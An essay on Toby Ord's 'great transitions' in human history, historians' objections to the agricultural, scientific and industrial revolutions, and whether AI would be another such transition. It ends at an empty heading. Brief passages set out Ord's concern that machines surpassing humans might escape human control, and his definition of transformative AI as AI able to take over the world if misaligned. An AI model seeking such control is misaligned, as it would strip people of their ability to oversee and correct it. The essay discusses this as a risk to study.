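# Toby Ord's three revolutions in human history and whether AI would be another

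## The great transitions in The Precipice

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides human history by a few "great transitions", after each of which humanity's power over the world grew faster. The first three are the Agricultural Revolution about 10,000 years ago, the Scientific Revolution about 400 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution about 200 years ago. The next transition he names is the atomic bomb. He treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger still ahead, and other writers have since compared an AI revolution with the earlier ones.

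Ord works on ethics at Oxford University. His early research was on global health and poverty, and he helped to start effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. He wrote *The Precipice* to persuade general readers that protecting humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time. The history in its first chapter supports this aim by explaining how a species of foragers became able to destroy itself. To suit general readers, he moved most technical detail and qualifications from the main text to long endnotes. He also thanks several dozen expert advisers, including the historian David Christian.

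Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy it, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime able to keep itself in power forever. A dark age that lasted for centuries and then ended would not count, however many people suffered in it.

Power means humanity's ability to change the world, whether to improve the human condition or to inflict harm. A change can therefore increase humanity's power and still leave people worse off.

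Humanity needs wisdom, which for Ord includes maturity, coordination and foresight, to use its power without making a mistake it cannot undo. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), he explains the idea by treating humanity as a single person. A typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so this person is an adolescent, just strong enough to get into serious trouble. Humanity seldom looks further ahead than two elections, or about eight years, and Ord likens this to a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours. On the eighty-year life he uses in the book, the figure is about five and a half hours. He took the contrast between power and wisdom from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned in the 1980s that humanity's wisdom was not keeping pace with its growing power.

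### What counts as a great transition

Ord begins long before farming. He thinks early humans stood out less for their individual abilities than for their ability to work together, both with the few dozen others in their band and with earlier generations. Each generation learned from the last, added small improvements and passed on the result, so tens of thousands of people, most of whom never met, contributed to one body of knowledge. If everyone had had to start afresh, no one could have made even a crude iron shovel.

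Humanity was already slowly accumulating power when the first transition came. A great transition is a change in human affairs that meets two conditions: it "accelerated our accumulation of power" and it "shaped everything that would follow". An invention that made people stronger once but didn't speed up later improvement would fail the first condition. The second excludes a burst of growth that faded and left later history much as it would have been anyway.

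Ord gives no unit of power and no minimum acceleration, so applying the definition to a new case requires judgement. He also does not present his list as complete. He writes that such transitions have come at "several points" in history and that he will focus on three, but he does not explain in the main text why he stops at three.

In a 2019 talk in London, Ord gave nearly the same definition, with "progress" in place of "power". The book's wording suits his argument better, because progress is more or less good by definition and the transition that matters most to him made it possible for humanity to wipe itself out.

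### Farming, science and industry

Around 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent, in the Middle East, began to plant wild wheat, barley, lentils and peas to supplement what they foraged. They replanted seed from the best plants, which over many generations produced domesticated varieties with larger seeds and better yields. Domesticated animals gave them meat, hides, milk, wool and manure. They also pulled ploughs and hauled harvests, which Ord counts as the biggest addition to human power since fire. People in east Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently.

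Ord counts farming as a great transition because it changed how many people could cooperate. It cut the land needed to support one person about a hundredfold, so people could live in large permanent settlements, which began to unite into states. Some of the first cities had tens of thousands of inhabitants, and Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq, reached about a million.

Han China had sixty million people 2,000 years ago. Ord says this was about 100,000 times as many as foragers had ever united, which implies that the largest forager community had about 600 members. That fits his remark that such communities involved "perhaps hundreds" of people. He also says it was ten times the world's forager population at its peak, which would have been about six million. The hundredfold saving in land per person explains only part of the growth. On the same territory, it turns 600 people into 60,000,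 about the size of an early city. The remaining factor of a thousand must come from bringing many such territories under one government. On these numbers, much of the Agricultural Revolution was political. However, these figures count people living under one state, which is only a loose guide to how many worked together more closely.

Larger populations had more discoveries to share, and trade allowed some people to spend a lifetime on government, commerce or the arts. Over the first 6,000 years of farming, people developed writing, mathematics, law and the wheel. Ord singles out writing because it let people pass on more information to later generations, more reliably and over greater distances.

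The Scientific Revolution changed how knowledge grew. People had practised early forms of science since ancient times, and Ord finds the seeds of empiricism among medieval scholars in the Islamic world and Europe. But he says humanity developed the scientific method only about 400 years ago, replacing reliance on received authority with careful observation and a search for simple, testable explanations. The important step was discarding explanations shown to be wrong, which gave later investigators more reliable knowledge to build on and allowed knowledge to grow systematically instead of by luck.

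Some of the new knowledge had practical uses, so faster discovery brought faster invention. People began to see the world change within their own lifetimes, and Ord traces the modern idea of progress to this; most earlier narratives had been of decline or an endless cycle. He gives population counts for farming and incomes for industry, but no figure for the acceleration in science.

The Industrial Revolution followed soon after and supplied energy. Coal and other fossil fuels are the compressed remains of ancient organisms, so burning them releases energy from sunlight that fell on the Earth over millions of years. People had long driven simple machines with wind, rivers and wood. Fossil fuels gave them vastly more energy in a more concentrated form, and the steam engine turned the chemical energy of coal into mechanical work. Machines could then make goods far more quickly and cheaply,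 and railways carried them over long distances.

Ord puts most weight on what the Industrial Revolution did to incomes. Income per person rises only when total income grows faster than population. Until about 200 years ago, as humanity as a whole became more productive, its population grew to match, and the average person stayed a little above subsistence in times of plenty and a little below it in times of need. Total income has grown faster than population since the Industrial Revolution.

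### Gains and harms

Before the Industrial Revolution, by Ord's figures, 19 in 20 people lived on less than two dollars a day, adjusted for inflation and purchasing power. By the time he wrote, one in ten did. Literacy rose from one person in ten to more than eight in ten. Life expectancy, which had hovered between 20 and 30 years since the Agricultural Revolution, rose to 72. In 1800 Iceland had the highest life expectancy of any country, at 43 years; by 2020 every country exceeded 50.

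Nearly all of this improvement came in the last two centuries, a thousandth of the time humans have existed. Farming multiplied the human population and made states and writing possible, but for almost 10,000 years the average person lived no longer and earned no more than before. This is consistent with Ord's scheme, which tracks human power, but it means the three transitions can't be treated as three steps in human welfare.

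Ord concedes that each revolution did harm. In the centuries after people took up farming, they generally worked more, ate worse and had more disease. Science gave humanity weapons of destruction. He ranks the Industrial Revolution among the most destabilising periods in history. A few people took much of the gain, and exploitative labour practices led to the revolutionary upheavals of the early twentieth century. Inequality between countries rose dramatically and began to fall only in the two decades before he wrote. Industry also polluted the environment, damaged ecosystems and put species in danger, and burning fossil fuels released greenhouse gases.

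He also admits that a writer can pick from history to tell a simple story of ascent from a barbarous past. He answers that individual empires rise and fall, but the trend towards progress is clear across the whole globe and the longest spans of time. His figures support this for the last 200 years, but those for income and life expectancy are flat through the long agricultural age before that, so the case for progress in that period has to rest on knowledge, institutions and population. Historians also object to his account of the revolutions themselves.

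Ord also counts moral gains, chiefly the wider recognition of the rights of women, children, the poor, foreigners and minorities, and more recently a concern for animals and the environment. He says that reformers and activists won these gains, which did not come naturally with prosperity. He describes no transition that increased wisdom the way farming, science and industry increased power, and he writes that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". His remark about reformers helps explain how he can hold this view and still believe in moral improvement.

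### The atomic bomb

The first atomic explosion, in 1945, brought another transition, which Ord calls "at least as significant as" the three revolutions. In the 2019 talk, he said he believed it was more important than any earlier transition.

Ord gives the bomb this rank because human power, which had been growing all along, reached the level in 1945 at which humanity might be able to destroy itself. From then on, he says, the threat from within exceeded the threats from nature. He also calls nuclear weapons a discontinuous change, because at Hiroshima one bomb did the damage of thousands, and within a decade a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. But a discontinuity is a jump in the amount of power, whereas his definition concerns the rate at which power grows, and he does not argue that later inventions came faster because of the bomb.

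So the bomb meets the second half of Ord's definition much more clearly than the first. He also never quite adds it to his list. He calls the three revolutions "great transitions", but the bomb "another transition in our power to transform the world".

How nuclear war could threaten everyone became clearer only later. Early fears centred on radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. In the 1980s attention shifted to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. The smoke would darken and chill the Earth for years, crops would fail, and billions of people could starve, many of them in countries that had taken no part in the war. Ord thinks it is possible, but far from certain, that nuclear winter would end humanity.

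The date looks partly symbolic, because a nuclear winter would take far more bombs than anyone had in 1945, but there is a reason to attach it to the first test. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts from the book that some of the bomb's designers feared the heat of the explosion might ignite the hydrogen in water and burn off the oceans. The scientists thought this unlikely, but many worried that their calculations had missed something. They went ahead, taking what they saw as a small risk with everyone's future.

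Nuclear weapons also let a few people threaten the entire future in a few minutes, as Ord told the Future of Life Institute, whereas farming, science and industry changed the world through the work of millions of people over generations. His main example is the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a US warship dropped explosive charges as warning shots to force it to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun, and some had fainted in the heat and bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines sent to Cuba, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord thinks a strike would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war.

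Ord calls the period since 1945 the Precipice. In the conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, he compares it to named periods of history such as the Enlightenment or the Renaissance. He distinguishes it from the Anthropocene, the epoch that some geologists have proposed for the time of profound human effects on the environment. Geological epochs typically last for millions of years, but he argues that the Precipice can last only a few centuries, because a species that keeps running a serious risk of destroying itself will eventually do so unless it reduces the risk. The ages that began with farming and science had no such limit. He wants growth in wisdom to come next, and he quotes Barack Obama's remark that the science which split the atom "requires a moral revolution as well".

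### AI in the first chapter

Ord gives AI a single paragraph of its own, late in the chapter. He first discusses climate change, then introduces biotechnology and AI as two emerging technologies that especially concern him, and leaves the full discussion of both to chapter 5. He expects the threats from both to resemble nuclear weapons more than climate change, with a sudden breakthrough, a rapid catastrophe and a small number of people responsible.

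Ord wrote in 2020 that AI systems were improving rapidly, especially in perception, learning and general intelligence, where they had been weakest. By general intelligence he means the ability to overcome a diverse range of obstacles to one's goals, and he reported that experts thought AI likely to exceed humans in it this century. Humans control the rest of the world because of their unmatched mental abilities. If machines gained that advantage, Ord sees no obvious reason why humans would stay in charge. People therefore need to learn how to align the machines' goals with human interests before the machines become more powerful than humans.

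Ord does not call AI a great transition or a revolution anywhere in the chapter. He treats it, like engineered disease, as one of the dangers of the Precipice. But the reasoning goes back to the start of his history, because intelligence helped foragers accumulate power, and farming, science and industry all left that power with humans. When Wiblin and colleagues asked him about AI, he said it "knocks us out of that position" and spoke of humanity's chance to "survive that transition". He was talking off the cuff and did not connect the word "transition" to the three revolutions.

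## What historians say about the three revolutions

Ord's history depends on farming, science and industry having been real turning points, and historians have raised doubts about all three. Some argue that a single name covers many separate changes. Others accept that a change happened but think it was too slow to call a revolution, or that its effects were different from those usually claimed. They are criticizing the concepts, most of which are much older than *The Precipice*, rather than Ord.

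### Farming

In *Man Makes Himself* (1936), the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe called the start of farming the Neolithic Revolution, after the New Stone Age, and took the Industrial Revolution as his model. He proposed judging historical changes by whether they helped the species to multiply, so a revolution would appear as an "upward kink in the population curve". He found one in Britain, where by his figures the population rose from 6.5 million in 1750 to 16.3 million in 1801. There are no population counts from prehistory, so for that period he compared numbers of skeletons. Europe has several hundred times as many from the New Stone Age as from the whole Old Stone Age, although the Old Stone Age lasted at least a hundred times as long.

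Britain's population curve does bend upward, but less sharply than in Childe's figures. His figure for 1750 fits England and Wales, while his figure for 1801 fits the United Kingdom, including Ireland. England and Wales alone had about 8.9 million people in 1801, over a third more than fifty years earlier, whereas in Childe's figures the population grows to two and a half times its size.

V. Gordon Childe described the steps toward farming as gradual and their effects as cumulative. He treated the growth of cities, thousands of years later, as a separate Urban Revolution, whereas Ord counts farming and cities as part of the same revolution.

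Plant remains have since shown how gradual the steps were. Wild wheat and barley drop their seeds when ripe. About one plant in a million has a mutation that keeps the seeds on the stem, which is fatal in the wild but makes the grain easier to harvest. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford, writes that experiments suggest this mutation should take over a cultivated crop within one to three centuries. In the Middle East it took more than three thousand years. Sites from before about 9000 BCE contain no domesticated seeds, and many sites from 6000 BCE contain only domesticated seeds.

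Other estimates of how long the transition to farming took vary. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* gives 3,000 to 4,000 years for wheat and barley, and some millennia for Chinese rice. *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture* gives up to 2,000 years, and says archaeologists have stopped looking for a single core area even within the Fertile Crescent. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, the older belief in a rapid transition rested on early and much thinner data. Not everyone accepts the slow timetable. *When half is more than the whole* warns against simple readings of a main line of evidence for it, the share of domesticated cereals at each site.

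The Agricultural Revolution was many events, and no single generation would have noticed much of it. Ord can accept this, since he describes several independent origins and measures it against 200,000 years of human existence. The environmental historian Brooke (2014), in *Agricultural Revolutions*, defends the word on the same grounds, arguing that whether farming was a revolution depends on the time scale. If five million years of human evolution filled one day, three thousand years would take up less than a minute.

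The health evidence mostly supports Ord's concession that early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often. *From the Paleolithic to the Present* summarises findings from bones and teeth that foragers were taller than later peasants and less prone to malnutrition. One well-known case is Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around 1150. Jared Diamond reported in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987) that enamel defects caused by malnutrition then rose by nearly half, anaemia became four times as common, and life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

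Burials can mislead us about how healthy the living were, though. A disease marks the bones only if the patient survives for a while, so damaged skeletons may belong to the people who were better at withstanding illness. James Wood and colleagues named this the osteological paradox in 1992. Average age at death can also mislead, because a growing population has a larger share of children and therefore buries more of them, which lowers the average even if nobody's chances of survival have changed. Early farming populations were growing, and Childe's explanation for this does not require better health. Foragers could not add to the supply of wild food, but farmers could plant more, and even toddlers could weed a field or scare off birds.

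Ord's claim that farming led to states is more open to dispute. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the idea that there was a single path from foraging through farming to cities, kings and bureaucracy. Hunter-gatherers built the stone monuments at Göbekli Tepe in Turkey. Around 4000 BCE, farmers in what is now Ukraine built settlements that housed thousands of people, and the remains include no palaces and no clear sign of rulers. Graeber and Wengrow also take the slow pace of domestication as evidence that many people farmed a little for thousands of years without committing to it.

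Morris sees more of a pattern. He follows the anthropologist James Scott, who points out that large hierarchical states have generally depended on grain, because it ripens at a known time and has to be stored where a tax collector can find it, while tubers can stay in the ground. Ploughing with cattle, from about 6300 BCE, let one family farm two or three times as much land, and wealth became much more unequal. But the first governments in the Middle East date from around 3000 BCE, some three thousand years after domestication was complete there. Ord writes that farming *allowed* large settlements, which began to unite into states. Graeber and Wengrow's examples are consistent with that claim, but not with the stronger claim that farming made states inevitable.

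### Science

Steven Shapin, a historian and sociologist of science, began his 1996 book *The Scientific Revolution* by writing, "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution." He accepted that people in the seventeenth century learned a great deal about nature, but denied that they took part in one coherent event. The phrase became common only in the twentieth century. Most Europeans in the seventeenth century carried on as before, and the natural philosophers the phrase describes disagreed about how to study nature. René Descartes wanted to reason from first principles, Robert Boyle collected experimental facts and distrusted grand systems, and Isaac Newton put mathematics at the centre.

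The historian David Wootton replied in *The Invention of Science* (2015) that there was a scientific revolution. He dates it from 1572, when the astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a new star in a sky that was supposed to be changeless, to 1704, when Newton published his *Opticks*. Part of his evidence is that words such as "fact", "experiment" and "discovery" took on their modern meanings in this period. He argues that people needed these words because they were doing something new. Printing let investigators compare results and correct one another, so a refuted claim tended to stay refuted.

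Shapin and Wootton disagree more about what counts as a revolution than about what happened. Shapin looks for a shared method and doesn't find one, whereas Wootton finds a community that could settle questions and build on the answers. Shapin's objection applies to Ord's wording, because Ord says that humanity developed "the scientific method" about 400 years ago, as if there were a single method. But Ord's account mainly depends on the claim that people became better at discarding bad explanations, and Wootton gives good grounds for that. Neither historian settles whether better knowledge soon gave people more power over the world, which depends on how science was connected to industry.

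### Industry

Economic historians have spent decades lowering their estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution, even though it looks like the most secure of the three revolutions. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that Britain's national output grew by about 2.1 per cent a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3.1 per cent from 1801 to 1831. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley, in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), cut these figures to about 1.4 and 1.9 per cent. Because the population was also growing quickly, output per person rose by only about 0.2 per cent a year in the last four decades of the eighteenth century and 0.5 per cent in the first three of the nineteenth, a rate at which income takes about 140 years to double.

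Much of the revision comes from weighting the famous industries by their share of the economy. An industry that makes up 3 per cent of the economy and grows by 10 per cent a year adds only 0.3 percentage points to national growth. Cotton and iron changed dramatically while most people still worked in farming, building, domestic service and small workshops. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages hide what was revolutionary, such as the transformation of whole regions and the heavy use of women's and children's labour in the new factories. Both sides can be right, because a new way of making things can appear quickly and still take several generations to dominate an economy.

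The low estimates also imply that Britain was already richer in 1760 than higher estimates would suggest. Historians know fairly well how rich it was by the middle of the nineteenth century, so slower growth up to then means a higher starting point. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015) that income per person in England roughly doubled between 1270 and 1700, before there were any factories.

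The Industrial Revolution looks less like a clean break when set against longer trends. Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, calls a narrow focus on steam and coal myopic and places industry within broader and longer trends. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, includes a rough plot of the size of the world economy against the time it took to double. The Industrial Revolution falls "almost perfectly on trend", which suggests that growth had been accelerating all along. AI Impacts describes the analysis as very crude and takes no considered view.

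Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, has done most to connect industry with science. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he separates knowledge of how to do something from knowledge of why it works. Earlier societies had plenty of clever techniques but seldom knew why the techniques worked, so improvement stalled. In eighteenth-century Europe, learned societies, journals and encyclopedias brought craftsmen and natural philosophers into contact, a development Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment. He thinks it explains why the inventions of the 1760s and after led to further inventions, whereas earlier bursts of invention had died out. He does not claim that scientists handed inventions to manufacturers. The early spinning machines needed almost no science, although the first steam engines did rely on the discovery that air has weight and exerts pressure.

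If Mokyr is right, it is hard to count science and industry as two transitions that each sped up the growth of power. Science seems to have sped up the growth of knowledge from the seventeenth century, but most of the extra power arrived after 1800, with engines and factories. Someone could reasonably call this one long transition with an intellectual phase and a material phase. Ord can keep two transitions by counting knowledge itself as power, but then he needs a way to measure it.

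### Were people equally poor before industry?

Ord writes that income per person stayed "almost unchanged" until about 200 years ago. Many economists agree. Gregory Clark wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC, and the Nobel laureate Robert Lucas estimated incomes in all traditional agricultural societies at $400 to $800 a year.

Morris thinks this is wrong. By his estimate, a typical prehistoric forager consumed the equivalent of $1.10 a day, in 1990 international dollars, and a typical ancient peasant about $2.00. In the richest ancient societies, such as Athens in the fourth century BCE, the figure may have reached $3.00 to $4.00. People around 1500 CE ate no better than people in 4000 BCE, but a comparison of excavated houses suggests to Morris that their material goods had roughly tripled. He points out that Thomas Malthus, whose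 name economists attach to the idea of permanent poverty, argued that population presses on the supply of food but exempted manufactured goods.

Lucas and Morris disagree less than they seem to. Lucas's range works out at $1.10 to $2.19 a day, almost the same as the gap between Morris's forager and his peasant, although Lucas used 1985 prices. Lucas calls this stagnation and Morris calls it a doubling, but a doubling over ten thousand years is growth of less than 0.01 per cent a year. Ord is therefore right that no one before the Industrial Revolution would have seen living standards rise steadily, but wrong if he means that a Roman or an Athenian lived no better than a forager.

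Morris's dollar figures are also uncertain, as he acknowledges, because foragers bought nothing and he builds on rough estimates by the economist Angus Maddison. Graeber and Wengrow call attempts to measure ancient incomes "a bit silly". Morris puts more trust in energy capture, which is the food, fuel and other energy that each person uses. It is probably the closest available measure of power in Ord's sense. Morris calculates that it doubled about every 2,500 years between 10,000 BCE and 1800 CE, and has doubled about every 75 years since.

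In Morris's estimates of energy capture, growth speeds up with plough farming in about 6000 BCE, the first governments in about 3000 BCE, intercontinental trade in about 1600 CE and fossil fuels in about 1800. These estimates support the general shape of Ord's history well, since they include both farming and industry. But Morris credits the acceleration of around 1600 to trade organised from western Europe, and his list does not include science. The estimates also show a long stall after farming had sped up growth for thousands of years. Energy capture peaked in the first centuries CE, fell, and had only returned to about the same level when Columbus sailed. Morris thinks that Rome and Song China had each come close to the limit of what a purely agricultural society could do.

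### Where the Scientific Revolution disappears

Luke Muehlhauser began *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* as a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and finished it in his own time. It charts six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All six lines turn sharply upwards soon after 1800, and no other change in recorded history comes close. Life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation and then rose by about 36. He leaves out farming because it began before the records do.

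In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory* (2017), Muehlhauser lists the Scientific Revolution, the wheel, writing and the Black Death as events that schoolbooks call transformative but that left global well-being roughly where it had been for millennia. Open Philanthropy also says these measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Scientific Revolution.

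Three of Muehlhauser's six lines could not have shown a real improvement in the seventeenth century. He had no yearly data on life expectancy or extreme poverty before industry, so he drew smooth, slowly changing lines based on historians' general view. His source on democracy begins in 1800, and he set every earlier year to zero. The measures of energy and war-making come from Morris, who sees relentless growth in much the same numbers. The two differ largely because of scale, since a chart tall enough for the year 2000 makes everything before it look flat. Muehlhauser replies that the jump after 1800 still appears on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal proportional changes.

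The figures for output are less certain than they look in the charts. The series Ord uses, by the economist Brad DeLong, puts world output per person at between $90 and $200 a year from ancient times to 1800. Morris's figure for an ancient peasant, $2.00 a day, comes to $730 a year in the same 1990 dollars. Part of the gap arises because DeLong lowers early incomes to account for goods that nobody could yet buy. Even so, the two estimates differ by more than the rise that Morris and Lucas dispute. They are too uncertain to rule out a modest gain from science before 1800, but they do rule out a gain as large as the one from industry.

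The usual reply is that science took time to reach ordinary life. R Street Institute's *The great waves of industrial innovation* describes how people had to turn discoveries into inventions, inventions into useful products, and products into businesses large enough to spread them. Mokyr's work gives this reply some support, and Muehlhauser's charts can't refute it because they show when lives changed, not why. Muehlhauser says that even the assumption that industry caused the upturn is "quite plausibly wrong". The reply defends the importance of the Scientific Revolution but makes it less independent, because if science changed the world through industry, Ord's second and third transitions share most of their effects.

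### History in stages

Ord's way of telling history is an old one. In the 1750s and 1760s, Adam Smith in Scotland, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot in France and others developed what historians now call the four-stage theory, that societies pass from hunting to herding, then to farming, and finally to commerce. They thought the way people got their living explained the rest of their society, including its laws and government. Hunters, for example, own little and need few laws, while herders own animals that others can steal, so they need some kind of government to protect property.

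The older theory put the stages in the wrong order. Childe noted in 1936 that very few scholars still believed that all societies herded animals before they grew crops. The theory also encouraged Europeans to treat living peoples, especially Native Americans, as examples of what Europeans had once been. Ord, by contrast, applies his transitions to humanity as a whole and doesn't rank societies by how far they have advanced. But like the older theorists, he is confident that changes in how people get food and energy explain most of what follows.

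Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, attacked a different habit in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). Whig historians, as he called them, searched the past for whatever led to the present and produced "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". He thought this led them to mistake causes. For instance, they credited Protestant reformers with religious liberty, which the reformers had not wanted. Toleration came out of a long conflict that neither side could win. Historians make this kind of mistake when they shorten the story, because they cut the losers and the accidents first.

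Ord has to shorten 200,000 years to a few pages, and he defends himself against the charge of selective history by saying that he is looking at the largest scale. Childe made nearly the same argument in the 1930s, when economic depression and fascism had made progress hard to believe in. He wrote that the ups and downs of short periods hide any pattern, so a historian needs a long and wide view. He hoped that revolutions too remote to make anyone angry might "help to vindicate the idea of progress". Ord is also enthusiastic about "big history", which covers the whole history of the Earth and the universe, and he recommended several examples to Caspar Henderson in *The best books on Big History*.

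A long view guards against picking convenient episodes, but not against picking convenient measures. For example, Muehlhauser wanted to chart the share of people in slavery but couldn't find enough data. From his reading, he guessed that the slavery line might not follow his other measures until about 1900. A long view also leaves out things that mattered a great deal to the people involved. *Culture and the Great Escape* points out that, set against a million years of human evolution, England industrialised only 0.02 per cent earlier than China. That is two hundred years, long enough for European empires to take over much of the world. The main text of Ord's chapter mentions neither colonial conquest nor the slave trade.

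Butterfield's complaint applies more to Ord's account of human welfare than to his account of power. Describing changes in welfare involves judging which ones were good, and Ord describes a history of improvement. In a review for the *Church Times*, David Atkinson, an Anglican bishop, contrasts faith in "the myth of progress" with Christian hope. Describing the growth of power doesn't require the same judgement, and Ord's history of it ends with a species able to destroy itself, which does little to glorify the present. But he still chooses his turning points because they led to that outcome. Butterfield himself found this kind of history hard to resist, writing in *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949) that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity".

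## Whether AI would be a great transition

Other writers, not Ord, added AI to the series, some of them before *The Precipice* came out. Ord comes closest in his discussion of AI in chapter 5, which a reader copied out online as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. He writes that the move to a world where humans are no longer the most intelligent beings could be "the greatest ever change in humanity's place in the universe". He also calls it a "momentous change in human affairs", a phrase that also appears in the magazine excerpt, Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). His definition of a great transition opens with nearly the same words. But his subject in those pages is a risk, and he doesn't compare AI with farming, science or industry there.

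### How large a change

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known version of the comparison in 2016. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people misunderstood this definition, partly because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. It put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, counting AI whose effects would come after that date. Similarly, Britain's industrialisation may have made a transformed world almost certain by 1810, although most of the transformation came later.

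Karnofsky's definition specifies the size of the change but not what the AI would have to do. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that people were using "transformative AI" for anything from the effects AI already had to a change on the scale of farming. They proposed reserving the term for AI that would change society about as much as a single general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, and using "radically transformative AI" for AI that would change it as much as farming or industry did. Under both definitions, some of the change has to be irreversible. They also considered how many areas of life a change affects, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden the change is. The atomic bomb, for example, was sudden and irreversible, but its effects were less general than those of steam or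 electricity. They expected the smaller kind of transformation to come first, since people domesticated plants and built steam engines well before either had transformed society.

In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were misaligned with human interests, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Earlier in the essay, he offers these as alternative criteria, along with making half of all people permanently unemployable. AI that doubled the pace of research but could not take over the world would therefore meet the earlier definition but not the later one. His median date is 2038, with a one in ten chance that transformative AI takes less than three years and a one in ten chance that it takes more than a century. He thinks anyone should have a similarly wide range, because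 well-informed people disagree and most of them are individually unsure.

Ord also doubts that people will be able to name the year artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, even afterwards. AGI is roughly AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. He compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers notice the haze thicken but can't say when they entered the cloud, though they certainly did. The first farmers, who took about three thousand years to domesticate wheat, would have had the same difficulty.

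The doubling required by Ord's 2026 threshold is small compared with the accelerations of the earlier revolutions. On Morris's figures for energy capture, growth became more than thirty times faster after 1800. AI could meet the threshold and still accelerate growth far less than industrialization did. It could also count as a great transition under the definition in Ord's book, which requires an acceleration but doesn't specify its size.

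Karnofsky, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone all leave out the Scientific Revolution. One reason to do so is that living standards barely changed until the Industrial Revolution, as Muehlhauser's charts show. But the Scientific Revolution is the closest precedent for AI, whose most striking results so far are in research.

### Extrapolating from earlier accelerations

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three "growth modes", each with its own steady rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. It therefore grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar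 factor, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Each earlier mode had multiplied output a few hundred times before the next took over, and Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century. He has since argued that machine intelligence is the most likely cause.

The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. Hanson's model gives the industrial economy a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown that fast, and in the model it is still approaching that rate as industry takes over from farming. Hanson's later work uses a doubling time of about fifteen years. With that figure, industry grew only about 60 times as fast as farming, and the forecast doubling time for the next era is between three weeks and three months.

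In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that estimates of population and output before about 1500 are largely guesswork and can't support claims about how growth rates changed. He was mainly criticizing a different theory from Hanson's, that growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger, but Hanson's curve depends on the same kind of data. Hanson used DeLong's series, whose figures for ancient income are less than a third of Morris's.

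I think Garfinkel's objection defeats only part of Hanson's claim. A three- or fourfold error in estimates of ancient output amounts to about two doublings, spread over thousands of years. Even with that error, we could distinguish an economy that doubles in a millennium from one that doubles in a couple of decades. But we could easily be unable to tell whether the growth rate jumped from one steady level to another or rose gradually, and Hanson's forecast of another jump depends on the earlier jumps having happened.

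Better data would still leave very few cases. Three growth modes have only two jumps between them, and Hanson found that a sum of four exponential curves also fitted his data well. Morris's estimates show four accelerations. Robert Ayres, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite, counts five technological transformations since 1770 alone.

We can learn little about the timing of transitions from a list as short as Ord's. He puts about 9,600 years between the Agricultural and Scientific Revolutions and 200 between the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions, so the second gap is a forty-eighth of the first. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, the next transition would have come about four years after the Industrial Revolution. Without the Scientific Revolution, the list has only one gap and so shows no trend. The list also includes only successes, so it omits Rome and Song China, which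 did not break through the limits of an agricultural economy.

Growth has sped up enormously before, so the rates of the past century are not guaranteed to continue. Whether AI will cause the next acceleration, and when, depends on what AI can do.

### A century of research in a decade

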